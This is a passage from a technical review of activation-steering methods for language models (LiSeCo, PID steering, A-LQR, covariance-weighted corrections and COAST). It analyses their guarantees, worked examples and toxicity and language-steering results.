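The minimum is at $b = 100/101$, or about 0.99.

| | Correction at layer 1 | Correction at layer 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer | (−1, 0) | (0, −10) | 101 |
| Joint optimum | (−1, −0.990) | (0, −0.099) | 1.99 |

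The gap depends on how much the layer amplifies the second entry. If the factor is $g$ instead of 10, the greedy cost is $1 + g^2$ and the joint optimum is $1 + g^2/(1+g^2)$. As $g$ increases, the greedy cost grows without limit, while the optimum stays below 2. At $g = 1$, where the layer leaves the entry unchanged, the costs are 2 and 1.5. At $g = 0.1$, they are almost equal.

Cheng and colleagues defend correcting one layer at a time because the layers are non-convex, so no method is sure to find the joint optimum, and because the objective is only a proxy for staying close to the original model. Both points are fair, but neither justifies the shortcut in a case like this one, where a little planning across layers would make the objective 50 times smaller. A difference that large matters even if the objective is only a proxy for text quality.

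Greedy correction also has to be repeated. It moves an activation exactly to the boundary, so any later update that points even slightly towards the unsafe side moves it back across. In the earlier example with probe weights $(3, 4)$ and a threshold of 0.1, the corrected activation was $(0.256, -0.742)$, with a raw score of $-2.20$. If the next layer adds $(0.1, 0.1)$, the score rises by 0.7 and the predicted probability goes from 0.1 to 0.18. Assuming the next probe has the same weights, LiSeCo then has to make a second correction of length 0.14.

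Such pushes are to be expected because, if the prompt contains insults, attention can reintroduce information from those tokens at every layer. The boundary also changes from layer to layer because each layer has its own probe, so an activation on one layer's boundary may lie well past the next layer's.

### Which layers to control

Cheng and colleagues steered output from English to Spanish, controlling several different sets of layers to compare them. An external scorer estimated the probability that the output was Spanish. The researchers measured naturalness by perplexity under a separate language model, Qwen-2.5-3B. Perplexity is high when that model assigns the text low probability.

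| Controlled layers | P(Spanish): Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Perplexity: Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.437 | 0.456 | 0.467 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 16.2 |
| Middle only | 0.783 | 0.456 | 0.574 | 9.0 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Last only | 0.400 | 0.446 | 0.416 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 7.8 |
| First eight | 0.803 | 0.456 | 0.763 | 14.1 | 10.7 | 19.5 |
| From layer 8 on | 0.987 | 0.919 | 0.988 | 11.0 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
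| All | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.975 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 41.8 |

The low values may mean that steering had no effect. Half of the prompts in the language test set are Spanish, so if the ablation used the whole set, an unsteered model would score about one half. The results include no unsteered run, but Gemma's identical score of 0.456 in three different settings also suggests that steering had no effect. Correcting only the last layer apparently did nothing for any of the models, even though the last probe's constraint held, so guaranteeing that constraint may not be enough to change a model's output.

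For Gemma, controlling the first eight layers together did no better than controlling the first or the middle layer alone, so Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that several layers always beat one is too strong. The advantage of controlling every layer from layer 8 on is much clearer.

Adding the early layers to that set did not improve results for Llama and made them slightly worse for Mistral. It also raised perplexity from 11.0 to 21.5 for Llama and from 11.8 to 41.8 for Mistral. Gemma improved slightly, with no loss of naturalness. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the first layers are still building a representation of the text's meaning, and that a correction there disturbs this representation before it is complete.

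A weakness of the objective is that it counts a correction of length 1 the same at every layer, even though an early correction passes through many more layers before it reaches the output. LiSeCo compensates for this with a manually chosen default, which is to start correcting after layer 8.

### Steering vectors with a memory of past errors

In control engineering, a disturbance is a force that keeps pushing the state away from its target. The textbook remedy is a PID controller, which responds to the current error (the proportional term), the sum of past errors (the integral term), and the error's rate of change (the derivative term). *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Pham et al., 2026) uses a PID controller to compute steering vectors.

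Their error $r_t$ is the difference in means for the desired behaviour at layer $t$, measured after steering the earlier layers. The steering vector is

$$u_t = K_P\,r_t + K_I\sum_{j<t} r_j + K_D\,(r_t - r_{t-1}),$$

where the three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ are numbers that the user sets. If the error along some direction was 4, then 3, and is now 2, gains of 1, 0.05 and 0.01 give $2 + 0.05 \times 7 - 0.01 \times 1 = 2.34$. The integral part lengthens the step because the error has persisted, and the derivative part shortens it a little because the error is already falling.

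The method uses feedback from layer to layer to compute the vectors on training prompts, then keeps them fixed during generation. It therefore accounts for how the layers respond on average, but unlike LiSeCo, it doesn't adjust to the current activation.

For the analysis, Nguyen and colleagues replace each layer by its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. The average error then follows

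$$e_{t+1} = A_t\,(e_t - u_t) + d_t,$$

where $A_t$ is the average Jacobian and $d_t$ is a disturbance that arises because different prompts respond differently.

In one dimension with $A = 0.9$ and $d = 0.1$, a proportional controller with $K_P = 0.5$ settles where $e = 0.45\,e + 0.1$, which leaves a permanent error of 0.18. Nguyen and colleagues prove that proportional control generally leaves such an error, and show that standard difference-in-means steering is proportional control. Adding an integral term with $K_I = 0.05$ eventually brings the error in this example to zero, because the sum of past errors keeps growing until the term offsets the disturbance. However, the slowest part of the error shrinks by only a tenth per layer, so about 8% of it remains after 24 layers. Nguyen and colleagues' demonstrations of the effect include a randomly initialised network with 150 layers.

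The general guarantee for the integral part has a problem. Let $M$ be an upper limit on the size of the Jacobians and $q$ an upper limit on the size of $(1-K_P)A_t$. The paper states that if $q + M K_I < 1$, the error stays bounded for bounded disturbances, and the integral part cancels the portion of the disturbance that the layers allow it to reach. The proof depends on the eigenvalues of

$$\begin{pmatrix} q & M K_I \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

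all being smaller than 1 in size. They solve $\lambda^2 - (q+1)\lambda + (q - M K_I) = 0$, but the paper prints the last term as $q + M K_I$. With the correct sign, the left-hand side is negative at $\lambda = 1$, so one eigenvalue is always above 1 and the argument fails.

The stated condition isn't sufficient either. If a one-dimensional layer multiplies the error by $-0.5$, with $K_P = 0.5$ and $K_I = 0.1$, then $q + M K_I = 0.30$, which is below 1, but the accumulated error eventually grows by about 4% per layer. The layer flips the sign of whatever the controller adds, so the integral part pushes the wrong way, and the condition doesn't rule this out because it depends only on sizes. The theorem that adds the derivative part starts from the same condition. Transformer layers add to the activation instead of replacing it, which probably makes sign flips uncommon, but the theorems would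 need to assume that flips don't occur.

Nguyen and colleagues had the models continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of web text openings ranging from harmless to highly toxic. The strongest competing method was Mean-AcT, which computes a difference in means layer by layer without PID's integral and derivative parts. In Gemma-2-2B, toxic continuations fell from 4.17% to 0.68% with Mean-AcT and to 0.51% with PID. In Llama-3-8B, they fell from 5.80% to 1.21% with Mean-AcT and to 0.72% with PID. The differences between the two methods are about as large as the spread between runs. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama.

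Tests of different gains support the theory better than the proof does. Raising $K_I$ from 0 to 0.05 sharply lowered toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, but larger values lowered it little further. A small $K_D$ prevented the problems that a large $K_I$ caused. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the gains one at a time and may have missed better combinations.

### Planning with linear models of the layers

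Dynamic programming fails for a language model because $V_t$ has no formula. In the classical case where every layer is linear and the costs are quadratic, $V_t$ is also quadratic, and a short recursion computes it. The resulting controller is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). Skifstad, Yang and Chou apply it to steering in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* and call the method Activation-LQR (A-LQR).

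They approximate each layer by its Jacobian $A_t$, taken at the average activation on desirable texts. If $\delta_t$ is the deviation from the target and $u_t$ the vector added after the layer, then $\delta_{t+1} \approx A_t\delta_t + u_t$. The controller minimises

$$\delta_T^\top Q_T\,\delta_T + \sum_{t<T}\bigl(\delta_t^\top Q_t\,\delta_t + u_t^\top R_t\,u_t\bigr),$$

where the matrices $Q_t$ set the price of missing the target and $R_t$ the price of intervening. The solution is $u_t = -K_t\delta_t$. The gain matrices $K_t$ come from a backward pass that starts with $S_T = Q_T$:

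$$K_t = (S_{t+1}+R_t)^{-1}S_{t+1}A_t, \qquad S_t = Q_t + A_t^\top S_{t+1}(A_t - K_t).$$

Here $\delta^\top S_t\,\delta$ is the cost of everything still to come, which is the role that $V_t$ played above.

On the second entry of the two-layer example, the recursion makes the early correction that LiSeCo misses. With a weight of 1 on both corrections and on the final error, it lowers the entry by 0.980 at layer 1 and by 0.098 at layer 2. The entry ends at 0.098 instead of 0 because LQR penalizes the final error but does not require it to be zero. As the weight on the final error grows, the first correction approaches the jointly optimal 0.990.

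For steering, $v_t$ is the difference in means at layer $t$, rescaled to length 1, and $\mu_t$ is its original length. The target is $v_t\cdot x_t = \lambda\mu_t$, with one strength $\lambda$ for all layers, and the rule is

$$u_t = (\lambda\mu_t - v_t\cdot x_t)\,K_t v_t.$$

Multiplying the bracket by $v_t$ would give the shortest step to the target, much as in LiSeCo. The matrix $K_t$ turns and rescales this step to account for the later layers. Because the bracket uses the current activation, the correction adjusts during generation. But the target is an exact value, so the rule also pulls back activations that are already past it on the desirable side.

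Recomputing the Jacobians for every token would be too slow, so A-LQR computes them once and reuses them. This works only if a layer's Jacobian is similar for different inputs. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B, using a score that is 1 when the dominant directions coincide. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in between. For prompts on a common subject, the score was around 0.5 in the middle layers, where probes detect toxicity best. This is well above chance but far below 1.

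The method comes with a bound on the deviation from a reference sequence of activations:

$$\|\delta_t\| \le \|\Phi_{t,1}\|\,\|\delta_1\| + \sum_{i<t}\|\Phi_{t,i+1}\|\Bigl(\|\varepsilon_i\| + \tfrac{L_i}{2}\|\delta_i\|^2\Bigr)$$

The matrix $\Phi_{t,i}$ is the product of $A_j - K_j$ over the layers from $i$ to $t-1$, so it describes how much of an earlier deviation remains after the control is applied. The term $\varepsilon_i$ is needed because an average of activations is not a path the model would follow, and $L_i$ limits how far the layer departs from its linear model. The bound requires twice-differentiable layers and a quadratic limit on the linearisation error near the reference. The bound shrinks across layers only if the controlled layers reduce deviations fast enough.

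Two things weaken it in practice. Skifstad and colleagues estimated $L_i$ as the largest value in a sample of runs, so an unusual prompt could produce a larger one, though the bound held at every layer in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B. Also, the theorem covers a controller that responds to the full deviation from the reference, whereas the rule they deploy responds only to the component along $v_t$ and aims at a different target.

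The measured reductions in toxicity are large. The next table shows the percentage of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts, with perplexity in brackets. S-PID, which Skifstad and colleagues built as a comparison, is a PID controller that reacts to the current activation. It has the same target as A-LQR but does not model the layers.

| Model | No steering | Mean-AcT | PID of Nguyen and colleagues | S-PID | A-LQR |
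|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 (8.95) | 0.50 (8.70) | 0.86 (8.20) | 0.80 (11.68) | 0.18 (12.26) |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 (6.74) | 0.72 (7.92) | 0.70 (7.59) | 0.66 (8.10) | 0.12 (8.35) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 (8.30) | 3.64 (10.03) | 3.52 (8.99) | 0.60 (8.17) | 0.12 (9.01) |

A-LQR cut toxicity by factors of 23, 43 and 27 in these models, somewhat less than the 30 to 50 in the paper's text. PID and Mean-AcT did equally well in Llama, Mean-AcT did better in Gemma, and neither helped in Qwen, so the advantage of PID over Mean-AcT that Nguyen and colleagues reported did not reappear.

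On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, A-LQR raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 46 to 64 in Llama-3-8B and from 55 to 85 in Qwen-2.5-32B. But Qwen's MMLU accuracy fell from 83% to 75%.

Comparing A-LQR with S-PID comes closest to testing whether planning through the layers helps. A-LQR produces less toxic text at the tuned settings in the table. In a separate sweep over $\lambda$ on highly toxic prompts, S-PID reduced toxicity more at low strengths, but its text became repetitive at high ones. The same $\lambda$ has a stronger effect in one method than in the other, so comparing settings with similar toxicity is fairer. In Llama-3-8B, 2.7% of S-PID's outputs were toxic and 54% of its word pairs were distinct, compared with 3.7% and 58% for A-LQR. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 0.4% and 58% for S-PID, and 1.0% and 56% for A-LQR.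 On this evidence, the benefit of planning is small and depends on the model.

A-LQR also slows generation from 47 to 34 tokens per second in Llama-3-8B, and its gain matrices take up 2 GB of memory. Much of this overhead looks avoidable because $K_t$ and $v_t$ are fixed. For a single attribute, one could compute the vector $K_t v_t$ once and discard the matrix. Each layer would then need one weighted sum and one scaled addition, the same as LiSeCo. Preparation would still require computing the Jacobians and tuning $Q_t$, $R_t$ and $\lambda$, to which the results are sensitive.

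Skifstad and colleagues criticise LiSeCo for treating layers independently, which they say leads to large perturbations. The two-layer example shows that this can happen. But neither they nor Nguyen and colleagues included LiSeCo in their experiments, so nobody has measured how much longer than necessary its corrections are in a real model.

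## What the per-layer guarantee says and what it assumes

LiSeCo's corrections may be longer than necessary, but each meets its own constraint. LiSeCo moves an unsafe activation exactly onto the boundary, where the probe's prediction equals the threshold $p$, and leaves a safe one unchanged. The theorem proves only that, after the check, the probe's prediction is at most $p$ for every token at every controlled layer.

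Theguarantee doesn't depend on the prompt, the language model or the quality of the probe. The derivation doesn't use how the probe's weights $w_t$ were obtained, so the theorem would still hold if they were random. LiSeCo would then push activations in a random direction, and the probe would classify all the corrected activations as safe, but the text would presumably be about as toxic as before. Any connection between the guarantee and toxicity comes from the probe's training.

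### Plots of the corrected activations

Cheng and colleagues support the theorem with an experiment. They set LiSeCo to target narrow ranges of predicted probability, from 0.01 ± 0.01 up to 0.99 ± 0.01, and ran the probes again on the corrected activations. For all three language models and every target range, the plotted prediction at each layer lies inside the range.

Unless the code had a mistake, the corrected activations had to land in the requested ranges, because the probe that grades them also determined the correction. The plots are therefore a check on the arithmetic. This check is useful because code that followed the misprinted formula in the appendix would have missed most of the ranges, and the plots would have shown this immediately. But the plots contain no information about toxicity. A probe trained on different comments would be a more informative test, and an external scorer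 applied to the finished text would be better still.

For the same reason, LiSeCo's probes can't also be used to monitor the model. Their predictions during generation will be at or below the threshold whatever the model writes.

### From outputs to activations

Cheng and colleagues have moved their published claims closer to the theorem with each version. In the abstract of the May 2024 preprint, they claimed a guarantee "in probability" that the intervention steers the output into the allowed region. In the workshop version later that year, they kept the qualifier but claimed instead that the intervention steers trajectories away from regions "corresponding to undesired meanings".

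The qualifier fits neither claim very well. The inequality for the probe holds with certainty. A claim about outputs or meanings requires the probability that the text is unsafe despite the corrections, which the derivation doesn't include.

An intermediate revision, still under the old title, drops the qualifier and states the guarantee for activations. Its list of contributions still includes the claim that outputs fall within the target range. The revision argues that, by the last layer, the activations have satisfied the probes at every controlled layer, so the model draws the next token from a "globally allowed" distribution. In the abstract of the 2026 version, the guarantee covers only the activations, and controlling them is "a step towards" controlling behaviour. Cheng and colleagues now present the effect on text as a hypothesis, which their experiments test.

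The next token can be unsafe even if the activations pass the probe's check at every layer. Suppose that activations have two entries, that the last layer's probe weights are $(1, 0)$, and that the threshold is 0.1, which permits a raw score of at most $-2.2$. The vocabulary has two tokens, an insult with unembedding weights $(0.1, 1)$ and a compliment with unembedding weights $(-1, 0)$. The activation $(-2.2, 5)$ passes the check, but it gives the insult a score of $0.1 \times (-2.2) + 5 = 4.78$ and the compliment a score of $2.2$, so the model picks the insult with a probability of 93%. The insult's high score comes from the second entry, which has zero weight in the probe.

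Real models do something similar. In one published example, Mistral-7B continues a line of English poetry under a constraint that requires Spanish. After a few Spanish sentences, it writes "The sunrise" and then finishes the sentence in Spanish. The activations that produced those two English words had passed the check at every controlled layer.

### A sufficient condition

The appendix of the 2026 version contains a lemma on when controlling activations would be enough to control text. It has a single condition:

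$$f_t(x) = a\bigl(\ell_T(\cdots\ell_{t+1}(x)\cdots)\bigr)\quad\text{for every } x\in\mathbb{R}^d.$$

Here $f_t(x) = \sigma(w_t\cdot x)$ is the probe's prediction, $a$ is the external scorer, and $\ell_{t+1}$ to $\ell_T$ are the remaining layers. For every possible activation $x$, the probe's prediction must equal the external scorer's score for the output of the remaining layers.

If this condition holds, the scorer's rating is also at most $p$, because the condition's right-hand side equals $f_t(x)$ and LiSeCo ensures that $f_t(x)\le p$. Cheng and colleagues expect the condition to hold only rarely.

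As written, the formula omits the steps between the last layer's vector and the complete text that the scorer rates. The model has to unembed the vector, draw a token, and repeat the whole pass for each further token, up to 100 times in the experiments. Each pass determines the probabilities for only one token, but toxicity often depends on how words combine. Small risks per token also add up over a long text. If each of 100 tokens had an independent 0.5% chance of adding an insult, 39% of the texts would contain at least one.

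Sampling causes a further problem because two runs from the same activation can produce texts with different ratings, and the probe's single prediction can't equal both. In the experiments, the model samples each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches 30%. It also lowers the scores of tokens already in the text.

One repair is to replace the rating with its average over all the texts the model might write from this point on. If the probe matched this average exactly, individual texts could still be toxic, but we could bound their share. When the average rating is at most $p$, no more than $2p$ of the texts can have a rating of 0.5 or higher, because a larger share would raise the average above $p$. For LiSeCo's best threshold of 0.005, at most 1% of the texts would be toxic. The 2024 abstract seemed to offer this kind of guarantee "in probability".

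The repaired condition is still far too strong. A linear probe's prediction depends on the activation only through the raw score, so any two activations with the same raw score would need to have the same average toxicity. In Llama-3-8B, the other 4,095 directions have to hold everything else the model represents about the text, such as whether it is a recipe or a quarrel. Under this condition, none of that could affect how toxic the continuation is on average. The remaining layers, which are highly nonlinear, would have to reduce to a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid.

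The probe's prediction cannot equal the scorer's rating for *every* activation. A scorer that ends in a sigmoid or softmax never returns exactly 1, and there are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so the highest rating among them is below 1. The probe's prediction approaches 1 as the activation moves farther along $w_t$, so for some activations it exceeds that highest rating.

Equality fails even if we leave out such extreme activations, which would be reasonable because they don't occur in practice. Cheng and colleagues mention only activations that the model can reach when they discuss the lemma. On ordinary text, even the best toxicity probes misclassify about one in ten test comments. These probes only have to judge text that the model has just read, which should be easier than predicting text that doesn't exist yet.

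The layer ablation provides separate evidence against the condition. The lemma concerns a single layer, so if its condition held at some layer, correcting that layer alone would be enough. No single layer in the ablation steered as reliably as the default set, which rules the condition out for the layers tested. If the condition held at two successive layers, their probes' predictions would also have to match, so the later layer would never need a further correction. Counting how often later layers do need one would be an easy way to measure how far the probes are from meeting the condition.

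The intermediate revision describes the condition as sufficient in its appendix but incorrectly describes it as necessary in its discussion section. A probe that always overstated the toxicity of the coming text would violate the equation everywhere and still keep the text within the limit. Safety only requires that no activation with an approved prediction leads to a bad text. This requirement is much weaker than equality, but it is nearly the same as the desired conclusion, so assuming it would prove very little.

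In control theory, reachability describes which states a system can be brought to with the available inputs. LiSeCo can move a single activation to any point in the space, including any point in the safe half-space, because it can add any vector. Which texts it can make the model produce is an open question. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, a survey of work that combines control theory and language models, conclude that activation engineering has no formal theory of reachability and that its effect depends on the local geometry of the model's representations. They discuss steering with added style vectors, but LiSeCo lacks such a theory too.

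### After the last controlled layer

When a layer pushes a corrected activation back across the boundary, the probe at the next controlled layer can detect the crossing, but any crossing after the last controlled layer goes undetected.

With LiSeCo's default choice of layers, little of the network remains that could undo its corrections. But the example with the insult and the compliment shows that the remaining step, the unembedding, can still lead to toxic output. The softmax also gives every token a probability above zero, so no limit on a raw score can exclude a token. The sampling rule can exclude unlikely tokens, but it does so regardless of their toxicity.

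### The influence of earlier tokens

At each layer, attention computes two vectors from every earlier token: a key, which determines how much weight the token gets, and a value, which determines what information it passes on. The model stores both to avoid recomputing them. LiSeCo corrects the activation the model is about to sample a token from, but it doesn't change the prompt's stored keys and values, which continue to influence each new token.

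Corrections to generated tokens partly persist, because the later layers compute their keys and values from corrected activations. But each generated token also enters the next pass through its embedding, before any correction. If the model samples an insult, the insult becomes part of the text, and the first eight layers process it without correction.

Cheng and colleagues list as a limitation that LiSeCo works less well on prompts that already show the unwanted attribute, which makes it "preemptive, rather than retroactive". This matters for safety because users would most want the control to work on hostile or toxic prompts. The guarantee is also least informative for these prompts, since the probes classify the activations as safe just as they do for a harmless prompt.

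In the language experiments, when Gemma-2-2B had to continue an English sentence about flights in Spanish, it wrote about a dozen more words in English before it switched. With a prompt from the European Parliament, it wrote over 20. At each of those words, the corrected activations met the condition for Spanish. The English prompt probably caused the delay, and each further English word would have strengthened its influence. These are single examples from the weakest of the three models, so they show that the delay can happen but not how common it is.

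LiSeCo could also correct the prompt's activations before generation begins. This would reduce their influence, but it might damage the model's representation of what the prompt is about. To answer an insult politely, for example, the model has to represent it as an insult.

### Numerical precision

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but language models usually run on rounded numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, each entry can be off by up to 0.4%. In the earlier example with probe weights $(3, 4)$ and a threshold of 0.01, the corrected activation is $(-0.03141, -1.12522)$, which bfloat16 stores as $(-0.03149, -1.125)$. The raw score is then $-4.5945$, slightly above the limit of $-4.5951$, so the predicted probability is 0.010006, just above the threshold.

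A violation this small doesn't matter in practice, and aiming slightly inside the safe half-space would remove it. The error can be larger in a real activation because it grows with the size of the entries. An entry near 300 can be off by as much as 1.

Cheng and colleagues mention rounding when discussing the special case where the user asks for one exact score by setting the lower and upper limits to the same value. They note that numerical errors and the classifier's uncertainty make it impossible to guarantee that the text gets this score, and they leave for future work an analysis of how close it would come. The classifier's uncertainty is by far the larger problem, and it remains when the user asks for a range.

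### The rate of unsafe text

A weaker statement about the text does hold, and it requires no assumption about the network. Call a text unsafe if the external scorer rates it so. In general, the unsafe texts include some that passed the probes' checks and some that failed them. Under LiSeCo, every activation passes after correction, so the failures disappear and

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{every check passed}).$$

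The right-hand side is the probes' miss rate, the share of approved cases that turn out to be unsafe. All the remaining risk therefore comes from the probes' misses, and the theorem does not limit how many of these occur among corrected activations.

The probes' test accuracy doesn't limit it either. Suppose a model continues 1,000 prompts, and 300 of the continuations are unsafe without control. For simplicity, suppose also that each text is checked once, by a probe that is right 90% of the time in both classes. The probe flags 270 of the unsafe texts and 70 of the harmless ones. LiSeCo corrects those 340 activations and leaves the other 660 unchanged.

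| Activation | Texts | Unsafe without control | Unsafe with LiSeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed as it was | 660 | 30 | 30 |
| Flagged and corrected | 340 | 270 | anywhere from 0 to 340 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | anywhere from 30 to 370 |

With the same random draws, the 660 texts that needed no correction are unchanged, including the 30 unsafe ones. If the corrected activations behaved like those that passed on their own, 4.5% of them would lead to unsafe text, and the total number of unsafe texts would fall from 300 to about 45. If the correction had no effect on the text, the total would stay at 300. If it made the text less safe, the total could rise to 370. In all three cases, the probe classifies all 1,000 activations as safe, as the theorem guarantees.

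The optimistic figure of 45 depends on corrected activations resembling naturally safe ones, which is doubtful. Activations from harmless and toxic comments probably differ in many directions, but the correction changes only the component along $w_t$. It also moves every unsafe activation exactly onto the boundary, where few natural activations lie. The probe's test accuracy was measured on natural activations, so it is weak evidence of the probe's accuracy on corrected ones.

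The simplification to one check per text is also generous. Llama-3-8B has 24 controlled layers by default, so a continuation of 100 tokens goes through 2,400 checks, and a single flagged activation moves the text from the first row of the table to the second. At a threshold as strict as 0.005, most texts probably end up in the second row, where the outcome depends almost entirely on how the network responds to corrected activations.

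In one of the Spanish examples, the activations met the constraint but the text was in the wrong language. The prompt was a line of code, and Gemma-2-2B continued it with comments in Portuguese. The activations still met the constraint because the probes had learned to separate English from Spanish, and Portuguese looks much more like Spanish than like English.

The theorem doesn't imply that a stricter threshold leads to fewer unsafe texts, but Cheng and colleagues found this in experiments. The share of unsafe text fell steadily as they lowered the threshold, though it didn't equal the threshold.

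### A first step and a test of the probe

Cheng and colleagues answer that exact control of activations is a first step. Earlier methods guaranteed nothing at any level. LiSeCo provides a guarantee for one stage between the user's threshold and the finished text, and other researchers can now work on the remaining stages.

How useful the per-layer guarantee is depends on how hard the remaining steps are to guarantee. In the intermediate revision, Cheng and colleagues describe LiSeCo as a concrete case of Guaranteed Safe AI, a programme that David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. The programme requires three components: a specification of what counts as safe, a model of how the system's outputs affect the world, and a proof that the system meets the specification according to that model. LiSeCo has a specification for activations and a proof that they meet it, but it lacks the hard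 part, a model of how activations turn into text and how that text affects readers.

Their other argument is more persuasive. Because the activations are certain to meet the constraint, researchers can test what the probe has found by checking how well the text shows the intended change. If a fixed steering vector fails to change the text, its coefficient may simply have been too small. With LiSeCo, the probe's prediction does reach the requested value. If the text still doesn't change, then lowering the prediction that far at those layers was not enough, and the researcher has learned something about the probe and the network.

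A correction may still fail because the network does not use the probe's direction, because later layers restore what the correction removed, or because the prompt outweighs it. Correcting only the last layer largely rules out the second cause, since almost nothing follows that could restore the attribute. In the language experiment, this correction had no effect, which suggests that the last probe had found a direction that reveals the language of the text but has little influence on the next token.

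## Other ways to measure a correction's size and to choose where it lands

LiSeCo's correction points along the probe's weight vector because LiSeCo measures size by Euclidean length, which treats all directions alike. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a step of length 1 may be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. If the measure of size accounts for this, the smallest correction generally points in a different direction and reaches the boundary at a different point. The probe gives the same output at both points, but the effect on the rest of the network can differ.

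### Weighted distance

Let $\Delta = c - w\cdot x$ be the change in raw score that an unsafe activation needs, where $c$ is the permitted raw score. A symmetric matrix $M$ sets the price of moving in each direction, and the problem at one layer becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \theta^\top M\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\theta = \Delta.$$

An equality is enough here because the cheapest correction for an unsafe activation always ends on the boundary. Every nonzero step must have a positive price, or the answer may not be unique. Setting the gradient of $\theta^\top M\theta + \lambda(w\cdot\theta - \Delta)$ to zero gives $2M\theta = -\lambda w$, so $\theta$ is a multiple of $M^{-1}w$. The constraint determines which multiple:

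$$\theta^* = \frac{\Delta}{w^\top M^{-1}w}\,M^{-1}w$$

With $M = I$, the identity matrix, this is LiSeCo's formula. Other choices of $M$ are usually based on the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much activations vary in each direction.

In this example, $w = (1, 1)$, the activation is $(1, 1)$ and the threshold is one half. The raw score is 2 and the limit is 0, so $\Delta = -2$. We set $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, so the first entry has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 1. The last three columns give each correction's size under the three measures.

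| Weighting | Direction | Correction | $\theta^\top\theta$ | $\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ | $\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M = I$ | $w$ | (−1, −1) | 2 | 1.25 | 5 |
| $M = \Sigma^{-1}$ | $\Sigma w$ | (−1.6, −0.4) | 2.72 | 0.8 | 10.4 |
| $M = \Sigma$ | $\Sigma^{-1}w$ | (−0.4, −1.6) | 2.72 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

All three corrections lower the raw score by 2, so the per-layer guarantee holds equally for each.

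Weighting by $\Sigma^{-1}$ measures the correction in standard deviations. It puts most of the change in the first entry, where activations vary widely anyway, which helps keep the corrected activation plausible. Later layers should work better with values they often receive. Weighting by $\Sigma$ puts most of the change in the second entry, which varies less. This preserves the directions with the most variation, on the assumption that the model keeps most of its information there. The identity matrix weights all directions equally, which is reasonable if nothing is known about the activations.

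The two weighted versions therefore use the same covariance matrix in opposite ways, and the algebra doesn't determine which is right. Weighting by $\Sigma$ is dangerous when an entry has low variance. If the second entry's variance were 0.01 instead of 1, the correction would be about $(-0.005, -1.995)$, which moves that entry by about 20 standard deviations.

Neither version needs to slow generation, because $M^{-1}w$ is the same for every token and the program can compute it in advance.

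### Probe weights and the difference in means

Weighting by $\Sigma^{-1}$ also connects probes to ordinary steering vectors. Suppose that safe and unsafe activations follow normal distributions with averages $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The log-odds that an activation is unsafe are then a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant, with weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

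A probe with these weights is a linear discriminant. The weights satisfy $\Sigma w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, so the correction weighted by $\Sigma^{-1}$ is parallel to the difference in means. In the example, the difference in means is $(4, 1)$ and the correction is $-0.4$ times that. Under these assumptions, a difference-in-means vector gives the best direction for keeping activations plausible, and the probe determines the coefficient that scales it.

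Research on removing concepts from activations uses the same step. LEACE, a closed-form method, makes a concept undetectable to any linear probe. For a concept with two classes, it moves every activation along the difference between the class means until the activation's raw score equals the average score. *MidSteer* (ICML 2026) proves that the standard way of steering a model away from unwanted behaviour is a special case of LEACE.

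Real probes are not exact linear discriminants. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared probe weights with differences in means at every layer of two models. For compassion, the average cosine similarity was 0.99 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees. They attribute the low value to overlap between honest and dishonest activations in Qwen, where a probe tilted away from the difference in means classifies more examples correctly.

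The high values may partly reflect how Herbster and colleagues trained their probes. If training starts from zero weights and the classes are the same size, the first gradient step points exactly along the difference in means. A penalty on large weights keeps the probe closer to that direction. They used such a penalty and had only 50 scenarios or prompts per trait. LiSeCo's toxicity probes had far more training data and no penalty, so they could have ended up further from the difference in means.

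### COAST and the cost of side effects

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, a separate paper from the one on PID control, weight corrections in the same spirit as $M = \Sigma$. Their method, COAST, rests on the idea that a model has many features besides the one being steered, each a direction $f$ in activation space. A correction $\theta$ changes the feature's strength by $f\cdot\theta$. The average squared change over all features is

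$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f\cdot\theta)^2\bigr] = \theta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[ff^\top]\,\theta,$$

which they call collateral damage.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so the second moment of the activations, $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$, measured on ordinary text, replaces $\mathbb{E}[ff^\top]$. This gives more weight to features that are often or strongly active, and to combinations that tend to occur together. Unlike the covariance, the second moment does not subtract the average activation, so it also heavily penalizes steps along that average. This could help a probe without a bias term, whose corrections may otherwise disturb the component that all activations share.

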